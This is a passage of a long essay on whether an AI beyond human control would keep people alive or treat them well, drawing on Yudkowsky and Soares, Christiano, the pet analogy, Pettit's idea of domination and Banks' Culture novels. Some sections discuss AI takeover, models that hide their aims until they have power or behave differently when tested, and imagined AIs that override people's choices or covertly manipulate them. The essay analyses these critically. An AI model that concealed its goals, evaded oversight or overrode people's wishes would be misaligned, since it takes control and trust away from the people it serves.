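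But he also describes how it could, and the story weakens his argument. The AI waits a hundred years while people build robots that can do every human job and come to rely on AI for power, food and transport. Then it switches itself off, and the world goes dark. By then it no longer needs human servants. Being useful may protect people in the early years, but only until machines can do the work more cheaply.

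Yudkowsky objects that arguments from comparative advantage, such as Salib and Goldstein's, compare trading only with not trading, and not with taking the other side's resources. Suppose an AI could use the sunlight on a farm to make something it values at $77, while the farmers could use it to make goods the AI values at $5. The AI would do better by taking the land, even if the farmers' prices were fair. Similarly, European settlers did not always find Native Americans' labour more profitable than their land.

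The human courts that Salib and Goldstein rely on might deter early AI systems from theft, but by definition they couldn't restrain a superintelligence beyond human control.

### Who might be watching

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them in case someone else does. It might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or who would judge it by how it had treated its creators. It might also suspect that it is being tested in a simulation. Christiano suggests that people who had kept control of their own AI could run such simulations, let other AIs believe they had taken control, and reward those that treated people kindly.

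A small chance of reward could be enough for an AI to spare people. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a test, and that sparing people would then earn it a reward equal to 1 per cent of all its resources. The expected gain is one part in 100 million. If sparing people takes one part in a billion, the expected gain is ten times what the AI gives up.

The calculation assumes that the observers want people to live. If the AI thinks others are equally likely to reward it for using the Earth in some other way, the two incentives cancel out. Soares doubts that anyone would choose to spend resources on humans when there are so many other uses for them. We know nothing about how many kind aliens exist, if any, or what they want, so this argument can't support much confidence.

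Even if people survived, they might not have a good life. In the survival story Yudkowsky and Soares find most plausible, the AI keeps only records of humans, and aliens later buy a copy and run digital humans for their own purposes. The commenter on the Redwood notes put the chance that deals with aliens would save people at 5 to 10 per cent, and the chance that the AI's own values would at about 1 per cent.

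### Values learned from people

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which describes or recommends kindness. Developers then train them further to be helpful and harmless. Christiano thinks this gives AI at least as many ways to become kind as humans had.

A model trained on all this surely learns what kindness is, but that knowledge doesn't determine its goals, because it learns to predict the words of kind and cruel people alike. Someone in the same debate asked why an AI that inherited a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also inherit a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others. Even a slight taste for cruelty in an AI could be very bad for people who couldn't escape it.

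Most current chatbots behave helpfully most of the time. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why this shouldn't give us hope, and Soares answered by comparing training with evolution. A model may behave well because it cares about people, or because it has some other goal that good behaviour has so far achieved.

Tests can't easily distinguish a model that cares about people from one that doesn't. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to care or not, and that it would pass a set of tests 99 per cent of the time if it cares and 95 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A pass raises the probability that it cares from 50 to only 51 per cent. A failure is much more informative, lowering the probability to about 17 per cent.

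The 2026 experiments by Deckenbach and colleagues and by Santos-Grueiro show that the values a model displays can also depend on what it has learned about testing, but they don't show that its kindness is always a pretence.

The good behaviour of current models shows that training can produce considerate conduct across a wide range of ordinary requests, which should surprise anyone who expected only strange or hostile behaviour. It is much weaker evidence of how a system that could redesign human beings would act, because no current model has had that option.

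Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can explain good behaviour by an AI as easily as bad, which makes it hard to test. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. A review in Lawfare says Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open what will happen before the first superhuman system. If AI gains power gradually, people may see whether its concern for them lasts as its options grow, but they won't if the change is sudden or the AI hides its aims until it has power.

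### Alive but not well

An AI could want people to survive without wanting much else for them. The commenter on Redwood Research's notes gives an example with invented numbers. The AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, gains 10 by giving people a star to use as they like, and gains 1,000 by using the star for its own purposes. Killing all eight billion people would lose it as much value as giving up eight million stars, so it spares them. But it never gives them a star, because it gains 990 more units by keeping each one.

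People in this example might be comfortable, since they keep what they need to stay alive. Other kinds of slight concern would be worse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants everyone's wishes until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, and one that holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Another might let people change but steer them towards its own odd preferences. An AI could also give the last generation a pleasant life but prevent it from having children. Tegmark's zookeeper is another example.

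Some writers distinguish an AI that shares all our values but gives them a low weight from one that shares only some of them. The first might give people a small but wonderful world, while the second could do terrible things with any amount of resources. For example, if it valued everything we do except novelty, it might find the best possible day and make people repeat it forever.

Christiano thinks these examples make kindness sound harder than it is. If people wanted to help a weaker species that could talk, they would ask what it wanted, and if it hated their plan, they would try a different one. They wouldn't need a complete theory of its values to avoid doing something it considered as bad as death. An AI that cared this way would respect people's choices, including the choice to be left alone.

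Soares answers that giving people what they ask for can ruin them if they gain power before wisdom, just as a teenager could be ruined by the power to make a foolish decision permanent. But an AI worried about this could give people less power. They would keep roughly the lives they have now but be unable to do anything irreversible. Many would consider that a good outcome, though others would feel confined.

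Christiano's argument is quite persuasive if the AI cares even slightly about what existing people want, but much less reassuring if it merely wants there to be humans. Redwood's notes count it as death if an AI changes people so much, without their consent, that they become someone else. By that definition, all the existing people might be dead even if the planet were full of contented humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares would be disappointed even if an AI beyond human control did look after people. They call that outcome a terrarium and would think it a tragedy for people to lose the rest of the universe. Someone who mainly wants their family to live in peace might not mind.

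## What the comparison with pets shows

People who would accept a comfortable life under a kind superintelligence often compare it to being somebody's dog. Hundreds of millions of pets already depend on a far more intelligent species, so we can look at how they live and how dependence has changed them over generations.

### From Butler to Musk

The comparison dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper signed "Cellarius". He argued that people were creating their own successors. People would become the machines' horses and dogs, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and mend them, though he saw that this need would shrink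 once machines could reproduce by themselves.

Much of the letter is a joke. Butler discusses the prospects for courtship between steam engines and ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. But he is also making a serious point when he says that if people answer that they can't live without machines, they are already slaves.

In a later preface to *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalls that this letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the chapter that Standard Ebooks reprints as *The Machines*, a scholar repeats the comparison, but attributes it to people he despises for accepting "so dishonourable a future". They think that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, and that the change will be too gradual to upset anyone. The scholar's treatise leads his country to destroy its machinery.

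The best-known version of the comparison comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person* in Life magazine, quotes him as saying that if people are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Just before that, Minsky explained why nobody could simply unplug a computer that ran a country's defences or economy, and said "We would survive at their sufferance." He meant the remark about pets as a warning, with some black humour.

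The wording may not be exact. The article calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and Minsky later said that it had misquoted his forecast of human-level AI within three to eight years. Minsky also liked to shock people. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that a former associate of Minsky's advised him in 1993 not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky said it three times.

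Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cheerful. Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he easily could, and that people might one day be to robots "as dogs are to humans". Earlier in the interview, when asked about chess computers, he had said "I am rooting for machines." People have since combined the two answers, which makes Shannon seem to look forward to humans becoming like dogs to robots. Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, repeated the combined version within a week of Shannon's death. TechRadar still prints it, under a headline that describes it as a warning. Shannon did hope for better machines, but his remark about dogs was only a casual guess about where they might lead.

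The idea of humans as AI's pets was familiar enough by 2007 for Bailey (2007) to open a conference report with it, in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* In March 2015, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak told an Australian newspaper that he was worried, and wondered whether people would become gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. By June he was less worried. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes him as saying "We want to be the family pet", and HuffPost UK's *Are We Destined to Be the House Pets of the Robot Revolutionaries?* counted him among the optimists. He seems to have meant it as a hope, though he joked that he had started feeding his own dog steak because he wanted to treat others as he would like to be treated.

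Elon Musk gave a warning much like Minsky's in the same year, saying that people would be like pet Labradors if they were lucky. In 2016 he added that he didn't love the idea of being a house cat. He has since become more hopeful. Language Log's *The future of AI* transcribes a 2024 talk in which he put the chance of a future where nobody needs a job at perhaps 80 per cent, and worried mainly about whether life would still have meaning.

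### What owners do for pets, and to them

Many pets live very well. Americans spent about $152 billion on their pets in 2024, including roughly $40 billion on veterinary care, according to the American Pet Products Association. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 97 per cent of owners called their pets part of the family, and about half said they were as much a part of it as any human member. Similar care from a superintelligence could give people good food, excellent medicine and company whenever they wanted it.

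Owners also decide where a pet lives, when it goes out and which other animals it meets. A person in the same position might have a beautiful house and garden but need permission to leave town, though they might nearly always get it.

American owners have about four in five of their dogs and cats sterilised, partly to prevent unwanted litters and partly because it makes the animals easier to live with. Keeping dogs doesn't require this, since Norway generally forbids sterilising a dog without a medical reason. For people, it would mean that the AI decided who could have children, whether it used surgery or a painless drug in the water.

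Breeders also choose which animals reproduce, often for their looks. French bulldogs are among the most popular dogs in the world, but their flat faces make it hard for them to breathe, and most need a caesarean to give birth. Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) studied more than 580,000 British dogs and found that French bulldogs typically live 9.8 years, compared with 12.5 for dogs as a whole. Their owners love them, often for the flat faces that cause their breathing problems. An AI might similarly be fond of a human trait, such as childish laughter, and breed people for it at the expense of their health or judgement.

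Some owners give their pets up. American shelters and rescue groups took in about 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2024 and killed about 607,000, according to Shelter Animals Count. Many of the animals were strays, but others came from owners who had moved house, run out of money or lost patience. The United States has roughly 160 million pet dogs and cats, so the deaths equal nearly 0.4 per cent of that population. The same share of eight billion people would be about 30 million a year.

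Vets also kill pets that are in pain, usually at the owner's request and often out of kindness. In much of the world, an owner can legally have a healthy pet killed too. Many people would like the right to ask for a painless death, but a pet can't ask for one or refuse it.

These figures come from owners with limited money, space and knowledge, and a superintelligence would have far more of all three. Shelters kill animals largely because they can't find homes for them. Nearly 60 per cent of American dogs are overweight, according to the Association for Pet Obesity Prevention, mostly because kind owners misjudge how much to feed them. An AI could probably avoid both problems. But better medicine alone would not fix problems caused by an owner's tastes, such as a liking for flat faces, so how well people lived would depend a great deal on what the AI liked about them.

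How people fared as pets would also depend on how many of them the AI wanted. Saunders (2026) writes in *Exploitation Machines* that machines might keep some people as "pets or curiosities" but would not need eight billion. An AI could reduce the population gently by allowing fewer births.

An ordinary life under such care might be like that of Maria, an imaginary forty-year-old. She lives by the sea, in a town that the AI chose because people like her tend to be happy there. It cured her of a cancer before she felt ill. She paints in the mornings, has dinner with friends and has never worried about money. She has one child and would like another, but the AI has said no. Her brother used to live next door, but he kept starting fights, so the AI moved him to a town 500 kilometres away, where he seems calmer. She is allowed to visit him twice a year. Last winter the AI decided that her father's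 dementia had made his life not worth continuing, and ended it peacefully while he slept. Maria thinks he would have wanted one more summer. When she complains, the AI listens for as long as she likes and explains its reasons, but doesn't change its mind.

Many people alive today would gladly swap places with Maria. The AI in her story need not be cruel or careless, and a loving dog owner does most of what it does.

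### What domestication changes

Dogs have changed over thousands of years of living with people, though a single wolf that moves into a house remains a wolf. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment to see how such a change could happen. He and Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, bred silver foxes from fur farms and tested how each cub reacted to people. They let only the tamest breed, typically no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. By the sixth generation some cubs whimpered for attention and licked the researchers' hands. Trut reported that these very tame cubs made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth.

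Some of the foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, although the researchers had selected only for tameness. Many scientists took this as evidence that selecting for tameness produces the whole set of features common in domestic animals. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in 2019. They traced the foxes back to Canadian fur farms, which had bred them since the late nineteenth century, and found that some of these features predated Belyaev's experiment. The change in behaviour is much less disputed.

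Breeders use a simple formula to predict such changes, R = h²S. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, h² is the heritable share of the variation between individuals, and S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average. Trut put h² for tameness at about 0.35, and twin studies give similar figures for human personality. Suppose an AI lets only the most docile fifth of people have children. On a normal curve, they are on average 1.4 standard deviations more docile than everyone else put together with them, so each generation shifts by

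R = 0.35 × 1.4 ≈ 0.49 standard deviations.

If this continued for ten generations, or about 250 years, the average person would be as docile as the most docile person in two million today. The real change would probably be smaller, because strong selection reduces the variation it works on.

The AI might not intend any of this. If it gave more birth permits to families who caused no trouble, it would be selecting for docility, as Belyaev did. People might also cause this selection themselves, if those who hated living under an AI chose not to have children. Giving everyone the same number of permits would remove most of the first effect but not the second. A superintelligence that did want to change people could do so in less than 250 years by editing genes or by shaping children through their schools, friends and entertainment.

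It is harder to say whether dependence would make people less intelligent. Domestic animals usually have smaller brains than their wild relatives. László Zsolt Garamszegi and colleagues (2023) found that dogs' brains are about a quarter smaller than those of wolves of the same size, but that modern breeds, which are genetically further from wolves, have larger brains for their size than ancient breeds. Erin Hecht and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of Belyaev's foxes and found more grey matter in both the tame foxes and a separate line bred for aggression than in ordinary farm foxes. So selecting for tameness doesn't always shrink the brain, at least not within sixty years.

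The evidence on people is no clearer. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people could rely more on what others knew. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data a year later and found no such shrinkage.

Behaviour may be a better guide than brain size. In 2015 Monique Udell gave wolves and dogs two minutes to open a box with a piece of sausage in it. About 80 per cent of the wolves succeeded but only 5 per cent of the dogs, who gave up sooner. Dogs often look to a person for help with a difficult task, which is sensible because people can usually open the box. People living with a superintelligence might likewise try less hard, without any change in their genes.

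In *Erewhon*, a second scholar fears that machines will make life so easy that people with weak bodies will survive and pass on their weakness. That has partly happened. Glasses and insulin let people live well with conditions that might once have killed them, and hardly anyone wants to go back. This would be a serious problem only if the help stopped, but under benign dependence, people couldn't replace the help if that happened.

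### Whether kindness is enough

The moral question matters even to people who think the pet outcome is unlikely. Luck compares building superintelligence with boarding a plane. Most of us accept a small risk of a crash because we expect to arrive safely. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, we would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash, unless staying at home was even worse. So if the best available outcome is life as an AI's pet, and that life is bad, the case for building superintelligence is very weak.

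The law professor Gary Francione thinks that keeping pets is wrong even when the owner is kind. He and Anna Charlton live with rescued dogs and love them, but say that they wouldn't let dogs breed even if only two were left. The law treats pets as property, so an animal's most basic interests depend on its owner. Francione also objects to creating animals that must depend on others all their lives for food, water and exercise, so better laws would not satisfy him.

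Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka disagree with Francione about dependence. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they argue that domestic animals belong to our communities and should count as citizens, with rights to medical care, protection and a share of public space. Dogs can't vote, but they show which places and companions they prefer, and someone who knows a dog well can help others understand it, as carers do for people with severe intellectual disabilities. Donaldson and Kymlicka judge a relationship of dependence by whether the stronger party takes the weaker one's wishes seriously. They don't think dependence itself is shameful, since everyone depends on others in childhood and most people do in old age. They point out that ending domestic species, as Francione wants, would itself mean controlling the animals' lives and preventing them from breeding.

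Francione's argument gives people a reason not to create a world in which their children are born dependent on an AI. It is much less useful to an AI that already has people in its care, since nobody would want the AI to phase them out. Donaldson and Kymlicka offer a standard that such an AI could try to meet. Maria's AI doesn't meet it, because she can say exactly what she wants but this never affects the decision.

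An AI could do better and let Maria have almost everything she asked for. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that she would still be unfree. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is "arbitrary" here if the affected person has no control over it, even if it is well meant. As Luck explains, Pettit compares this with a horse whose rider leaves the reins loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider lets it.

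A government also has power over people, but Pettit thinks this is compatible with freedom if they can challenge its decisions effectively. Sparrow adds that the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. A friendly AI might consult people and follow their wishes, but they would depend on its willingness to listen, because they could not remove it if it stopped. Pettit's test for freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects dependence on an AI to change how people behave. They might work to please it, as cats and dogs work to please us, in case it turned against them.

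Sparrow says that even if an AI never wanted to harm people, they would be free only if it could not act against their interests. A formal proof would not secure this if the AI had a fixed but wrong idea of those interests, because the proof would guarantee that it kept acting on the mistake. Pettit would still call this domination, because people would have no control over the AI. Even if it didn't show that the AI was kind, a proof that the AI would step down after losing a referendum would come closer to what he wants.

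Pettit's definition may be too strict. The philosopher Thomas Simpson has objected that enough of your neighbours could always gang up on you, so if the mere capacity to interfere destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free. Defenders of Pettit can answer that laws, police and other neighbours make such a gang unlikely to form or succeed. Nothing comparable would protect people from a superintelligence, so Sparrow's argument holds even if freedom only requires that interference be difficult rather than impossible.

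Luck replies that some domination might be worth accepting. He observes that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to a perfectly good God, whom nobody could overthrow either, yet many people who value freedom hope such a God exists. He then imagines two futures in which people become decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In one, they succeed because their friendly AI can't act against their wishes, and in the other, the AI stops them. The second is clearly better, so Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us for good reasons.

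Luck's example shows that people shouldn't be free to commit genocide, but not that domination would be good for people who are harming nobody. An ordinary government also stops its citizens from killing others, and they can vote it out. His other example is closer to the pet outcome. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't give children the care and closeness they need without having power over them, and that children's interest in this care outweighs their interest in not being dominated. Luck accepts that adults are different, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right sort of master.

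The simplest reply to Sparrow is that welfare can matter more than freedom. A father whose daughter is dying of leukaemia would probably accept an unaccountable AI doctor, and it would be odd to tell him that her life isn't worth the loss of status. Sparrow says the benefits would have to be "spectacular" to justify giving up freedom, but an end to most disease would be spectacular. He also accepts that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets. His disagreement with Luck is therefore partly about how large the benefits must be.

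Non-domination also helps protect welfare. Rulers who answer to nobody usually come to treat people badly, and their subjects cannot stop them. If we could be certain that an AI would stay kind, this reason would be much weaker, and we would mainly value non-domination for letting us run our own lives. Nobody can be certain, so even someone who cares only about welfare has a good reason to want a way out.

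### How people differ from pets

A dog's owner has to guess what is wrong, whereas people can describe what they want, give reasons and point out mistakes. Owners' best excuse for deciding everything for a pet is that they can't ask it, and an AI would not have that excuse with people. Being able to ask would also help a kind AI avoid many of the mistakes that kind owners make. But speech gives people no power over an AI that ignores what they say.

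People would also remember governing themselves, at least at first, whereas dogs don't miss living as wolves. The first generation under an AI would have voted, protested and changed their governments, and their grandchildren would learn about it from books. People might therefore be less happy as pets than dogs are. To keep them contented, an AI could give them more say over their lives or make them forget that they had governed themselves.

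Dogs adapted to living in our homes over thousands of years. People kept as pets by an AI would start with minds that evolved for a different life, as a wolf brought into a home would. Comparing their prospects with those of a contented dog therefore assumes that the AI would either adapt its care to people as they are or change people to fit its care.

The comparison also makes humans seem kinder to animals than they are, because pets are the animals we treat best. Butler included cattle and sheep in his letter, and argued that our use of meat had made animals happier on the whole. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and few of those have had a good life. Even most dogs roam free and live largely on scraps, so they are not pets in the usual sense. Someone who says that a superintelligence will treat us as we treat animals has to explain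 why it would treat us like pets rather than like farmed chickens.

The most important difference is that people are building the AI, whereas wolves had no chance to decide what humans would care about. Developers can try to make a system care about people's choices as well as their comfort, test it, and abandon it if they don't like the result. This advantage lasts only until they lose control and won't protect people who discover a mistake afterwards, which is a reason to take great care beforehand.

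### A mother instead of an owner

Geoffrey Hinton wants to use that opportunity to build the motherly AI he proposed at the Las Vegas conference in August 2025, which he thinks would be better than an owner. A baby controls its mother largely by crying, which she can hardly bear to ignore. But she still decides what it eats and whether it is vaccinated, so in Pettit's sense even a loving mother dominates her baby. Babies strongly influence how hard their mothers try to help them but have almost no influence on what counts as help, so Hinton's proposal offers people devoted care rather than control.

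A mother is still much better than an owner. People give up a dog when they move to a smaller flat, but very few would give up a child for that reason. Hinton expects that most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is sensible, since an agent that cares about something usually has a reason to keep caring about it. But it doesn't help if training produces something that only resembles the instinct, and Hinton admitted that he didn't know how to build a real one.

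Other researchers quickly disagreed with him. Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet image collection, said at the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, preferred to aim for cooperation between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building in both empathy and submission to humans, so that an AI could pursue only the goals people gave it, within fixed limits.

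Li's answer describes a better future than Hinton's, but Hinton would say it isn't available because people won't be able to keep control of something much more intelligent than they are. LeCun rejects that premise, and if he is right, people don't need an AI to act as their mother. If Hinton is right, developers can still learn from Li's objection that such an AI should care about people's independence, not just their safety.

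Most mothers already want this. They let a child choose its clothes at five and its friends at fifteen, and eventually they expect it to ignore their advice. Their power is easier to accept because it ends. In Hinton's comparison people are the babies, and they would never catch up with the AI unless it made them far more intelligent, so it would have to hand over decisions to people who were still much worse at making them. For example, Maria's AI could start by letting her have the second child.

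## How Iain M. Banks' Culture novels are used as evidence

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote ten books, starting with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, about the Culture, a civilisation in which adults live permanently under machines far more capable than themselves and mostly enjoy it. Several people who build advanced AI cite these books when they describe the future they hope for, and critics cite them to explain what they would dislike about that future.

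### Life in the Culture

Banks described the Culture in an essay, *A few notes on The Culture* (1994). The Culture has about thirty trillion people, most of whom live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across. Machines do all the necessary work, so nobody needs money and people work only if they enjoy it. People normally live for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain, and can change sex over about a year by wanting to. A Mind runs each starship, and another usually runs each Orbital from its Hub, a station at the centre of the ring.

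The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties and may find sarcastic articles about themselves on the information network. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and everyone it affects, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub or another machine usually carries out the result, and the humans involved mostly pass messages. Passengers on a starship have less say, though Banks writes that even the most arrogant ship at least pretends to listen if they suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

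People can also leave the Culture, but they lose access to its technology, and Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals. Whole habitats have left too. Before a war with the Idirans, a rival civilisation, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority who voted against war declared themselves neutral, and many never rejoined.

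Maria, whose AI refused her a second child, would be much freer in the Culture. Banks says that nothing there is compulsory, so she could have the child, and her father could choose when to die. Her brother could keep living next door, perhaps with a drone to stop his fights.

But nobody in the Culture depends on Maria for anything a machine couldn't do better. Banks writes that starships don't need humans to run them, and that the humans on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

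### Why the Minds are kind

Banks gives several reasons why the Minds look after people. The Culture's humans and AIs began living in space at about the same time, and at first they had to cooperate to survive. For almost all of the Culture's history, AIs have also designed their successors to want to live, to experience and understand things, and to enjoy thinking. Banks adds that such a mind would not want to fill the universe with copies of itself, because a uniform universe would be boring.

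Kindness isn't among the traits he lists. A mind that wants to understand things might study people as we study mice. Elon Musk makes a similar argument about real AI in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), saying that a curious, truth-seeking AI will probably "foster humanity". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a curious AI could make something more interesting than people, an objection that applies to both arguments.

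*Look to Windward* (2000) contains a better answer. In the novel, civilisations have tried to build perfect AIs with no trace of their makers' values, and these AIs always leave the material universe at once. The Culture's Minds stay because their makers gave them some of the Culture's own character. So Banks, like Bostrom, separates intelligence from goals, at least in this novel. His Minds are kind because their makers succeeded in making them so, but he doesn't explain how.

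Banks writes that a few of the Culture's AIs have personality problems and must choose between redesign, a limited role and supervised exile. Nobody in the Culture seems to have a proof that a new Mind will be good. Older Minds watch it and deal with it if it goes wrong, which protects people only as long as most Minds are kind.

Banks didn't present the Culture as a forecast, and he begins his essay by saying that it doesn't exist. He thought AI was probably inevitable if people survived long enough, and that it was "quite possible" AIs would help their makers. But he doubted that humans could build anything like the Culture, because it is a rational civilisation and our history isn't encouraging. The Culture's people don't come from Earth, and he describes them as having almost no greed, stupidity or bigotry. Anyone who expects real people to end up in a society like the Culture is therefore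 more hopeful than Banks was.

### A game player, an ambassador and a composer

The essay describes what people in the Culture are allowed to do, but the novels better show how much those people matter when the Minds want something.

In *The Player of Games* (1988), Jernau Morat Gurgeh is one of the Culture's best game players, and he is bored. A drone called Mawhrin-Skel, apparently a misfit that Contact has thrown out, tempts him to cheat in a match and then threatens to publish the evidence. To escape the blackmail, Gurgeh accepts Contact's offer to visit the Empire of Azad, a cruel society that chooses its emperor through a vast and complicated game. Another drone, Flere-Imsaho, goes with him. Gurgeh reaches the final and outplays the emperor, who dies trying to kill him, and the empire then collapses.

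Gurgeh learns only afterwards that the purpose of his trip was to bring down the empire. The reader learns in the last lines, though Gurgeh never does, that the drone that blackmailed him and the drone that protected him were the same machine, working for Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service.

Uzwyshyn, who draws lessons for business from the novel, describes Gurgeh as "coerced into participating". Nobody would have forced him onto the ship, but he would have faced disgrace if he stayed. In a society without money or laws, people have little to lose except their reputation, so a threat to it is serious.

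The drone goes on steering Gurgeh in Azad. HILOBROW's *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (4)* (2024) identifies a crucial scene in which he walks through a city there at night. The drone has arranged for him to see how badly the empire treats its people, and he comes back determined to win. According to The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, Minds invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think, and the drone notices Gurgeh's personality changing when he spends his days speaking the empire's language instead.

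Gurgeh does contribute by playing brilliantly, since the empire would probably have dismissed a defeat by a machine. He also enjoys himself more than he has in years. But he believes he is playing a game while the Minds are overthrowing a government. He might have agreed to help if asked.

People matter even less in *Excession* (1996). A mysterious object appears in space, and a small group of Minds uses it to lure the Affront, a species that delights in cruelty, into a war it will lose. Neither the public nor most other Minds know about the plot. As part of the plot, a Culture ship helps the Affront steal a store of old warships. Gestra Ishmethit, a shy man who lives at the store because he prefers to be alone, dies in the raid without knowing why it happened. Other Minds eventually uncover the plot and deal with the plotters without involving any human court.

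The main human character, Byr Genar-Hofoen, is the Culture's ambassador to the Affront. Special Circumstances asks him to go to a ship called the *Sleeper Service* but gives him a false reason. The ship actually wants him to make peace with Dajeil Gelian, a former lover who has lived aboard it for forty years, still pregnant with his child. He can refuse, and he bargains for a good reward before agreeing. The ship's interest in Dajeil shows how kind a Mind can be, since it tries to help one unhappy woman during a crisis that could affect the whole galaxy, though she has no say in the crisis itself.

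*Excession* also has a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. Any Mind could do this, but the others find it so disgusting that they shun the ship and call it by an obscene nickname. People in the Culture therefore have excellent privacy, but only because the Minds choose not to read their thoughts. Pettit would compare them to a horse on a very loose rein, because the Minds could still take that privacy away.

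*Look to Windward* deals most fully with what people contribute. Mahrai Ziller, a composer from another civilisation, lives on an Orbital and is writing a symphony. He asks its Hub whether it could write a piece that nobody could tell from his own work, and it says it could. When he asks what the point of composing is, the Hub compares him to someone who spends days climbing a mountain and finds a party at the top who flew there for a picnic. The climber could have flown too, if the view were all they wanted.

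This is a good answer for Ziller, who likes composing. His audience also seems to care who wrote the music. Demand to hear the first performance in person is so high that people start trading favours for tickets, and someone complains that they have reinvented money. The comparison works less well for someone who climbs to rescue an injured walker, because the rescuer wants the walker saved and an aircraft does that better.

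The same novel describes the Culture's worst mistake. Contact secretly influenced politics on Ziller's home world, hoping to end its caste system, and set off a civil war that killed about five billion people. In revenge, some of the survivors send a soldier, Quilan, to destroy the Hub and kill billions of the Orbital's inhabitants. The Hub finds out and stops him. It then chooses to die, partly out of guilt for people it killed in the Idiran war, and Quilan dies with it. Hardly anyone on the Orbital knows about any of this. The Hub saves their lives, but they never get to discuss whether Contact should secretly interfere in other people's worlds.

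### What people in AI take from the books

Musk has named SpaceX ships after ships in the novels, and in 2024, according to Language Log's transcript, he called the novels the most accurate portrayal of a future with superintelligent AI. He mostly uses them to support a claim about economics. In a podcast reported by Fortune (2025), he said that money will disappear once AI and robots can satisfy every human need, and cited the Culture novels as the best depiction of such a world.

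Musk recommended the books again in the 2026 interview, after Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked how people who lost their jobs to AI would live and he answered that there would be a "universal high income". She said she didn't find the Culture very appealing because humans have little agency in it. Musk replied that they do have agency, "in their small way". Earlier she had brought up his old warning about pet Labradors, and he said that Labradors were pretty happy creatures.

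The historian Niall Ferguson, writing in The Free Press in August 2026, found this part of the interview the most illuminating. He says Musk acknowledged that his ideas about the impact of AI came straight from Banks, and he tells his readers they must read the novels. In the exchange itself, Musk only recommends the books as the best vision of an AI future he has read. But Fortune (2026) also reports that he has named them as the inspiration for his predictions. If so, he can't count the novels as independent support for those predictions.

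Beddoes told him that even if people ended up somewhere like the Culture, she was worried about how they would get there. The novels offer almost no guidance on that transition. Banks says in his essay that the Culture's formation was difficult and that the story is too complicated to tell.

Musk and Banks also disagree about who should own the machines. When Beddoes said that Banks was a socialist, Musk wasn't sure he entirely agreed, but Banks's essay leaves little doubt that Banks was one. He writes that a planned economy can be more productive and more moral than a market, as long as ordinary citizens help to decide its goals. In *The billionaire who did away with money* (2026), the economists Bellofiore and Vertova argue that Musk "takes the Minds and leaves the Culture", borrowing its abundance but ignoring its lack of private owners. Musk holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares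 in SpaceX, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He might answer that this won't matter for long because he expects AI to be in charge eventually, but until then an owner can decide who gets the benefits.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ends *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay about how AI could improve the world, by discussing *The Player of Games*. He takes Gurgeh's victory to show that the Culture's values can win even in a game designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition. A MetaFilter discussion, *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), quotes him describing these values as "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". He thinks that fairness and cooperation gradually bring people onto the same side.

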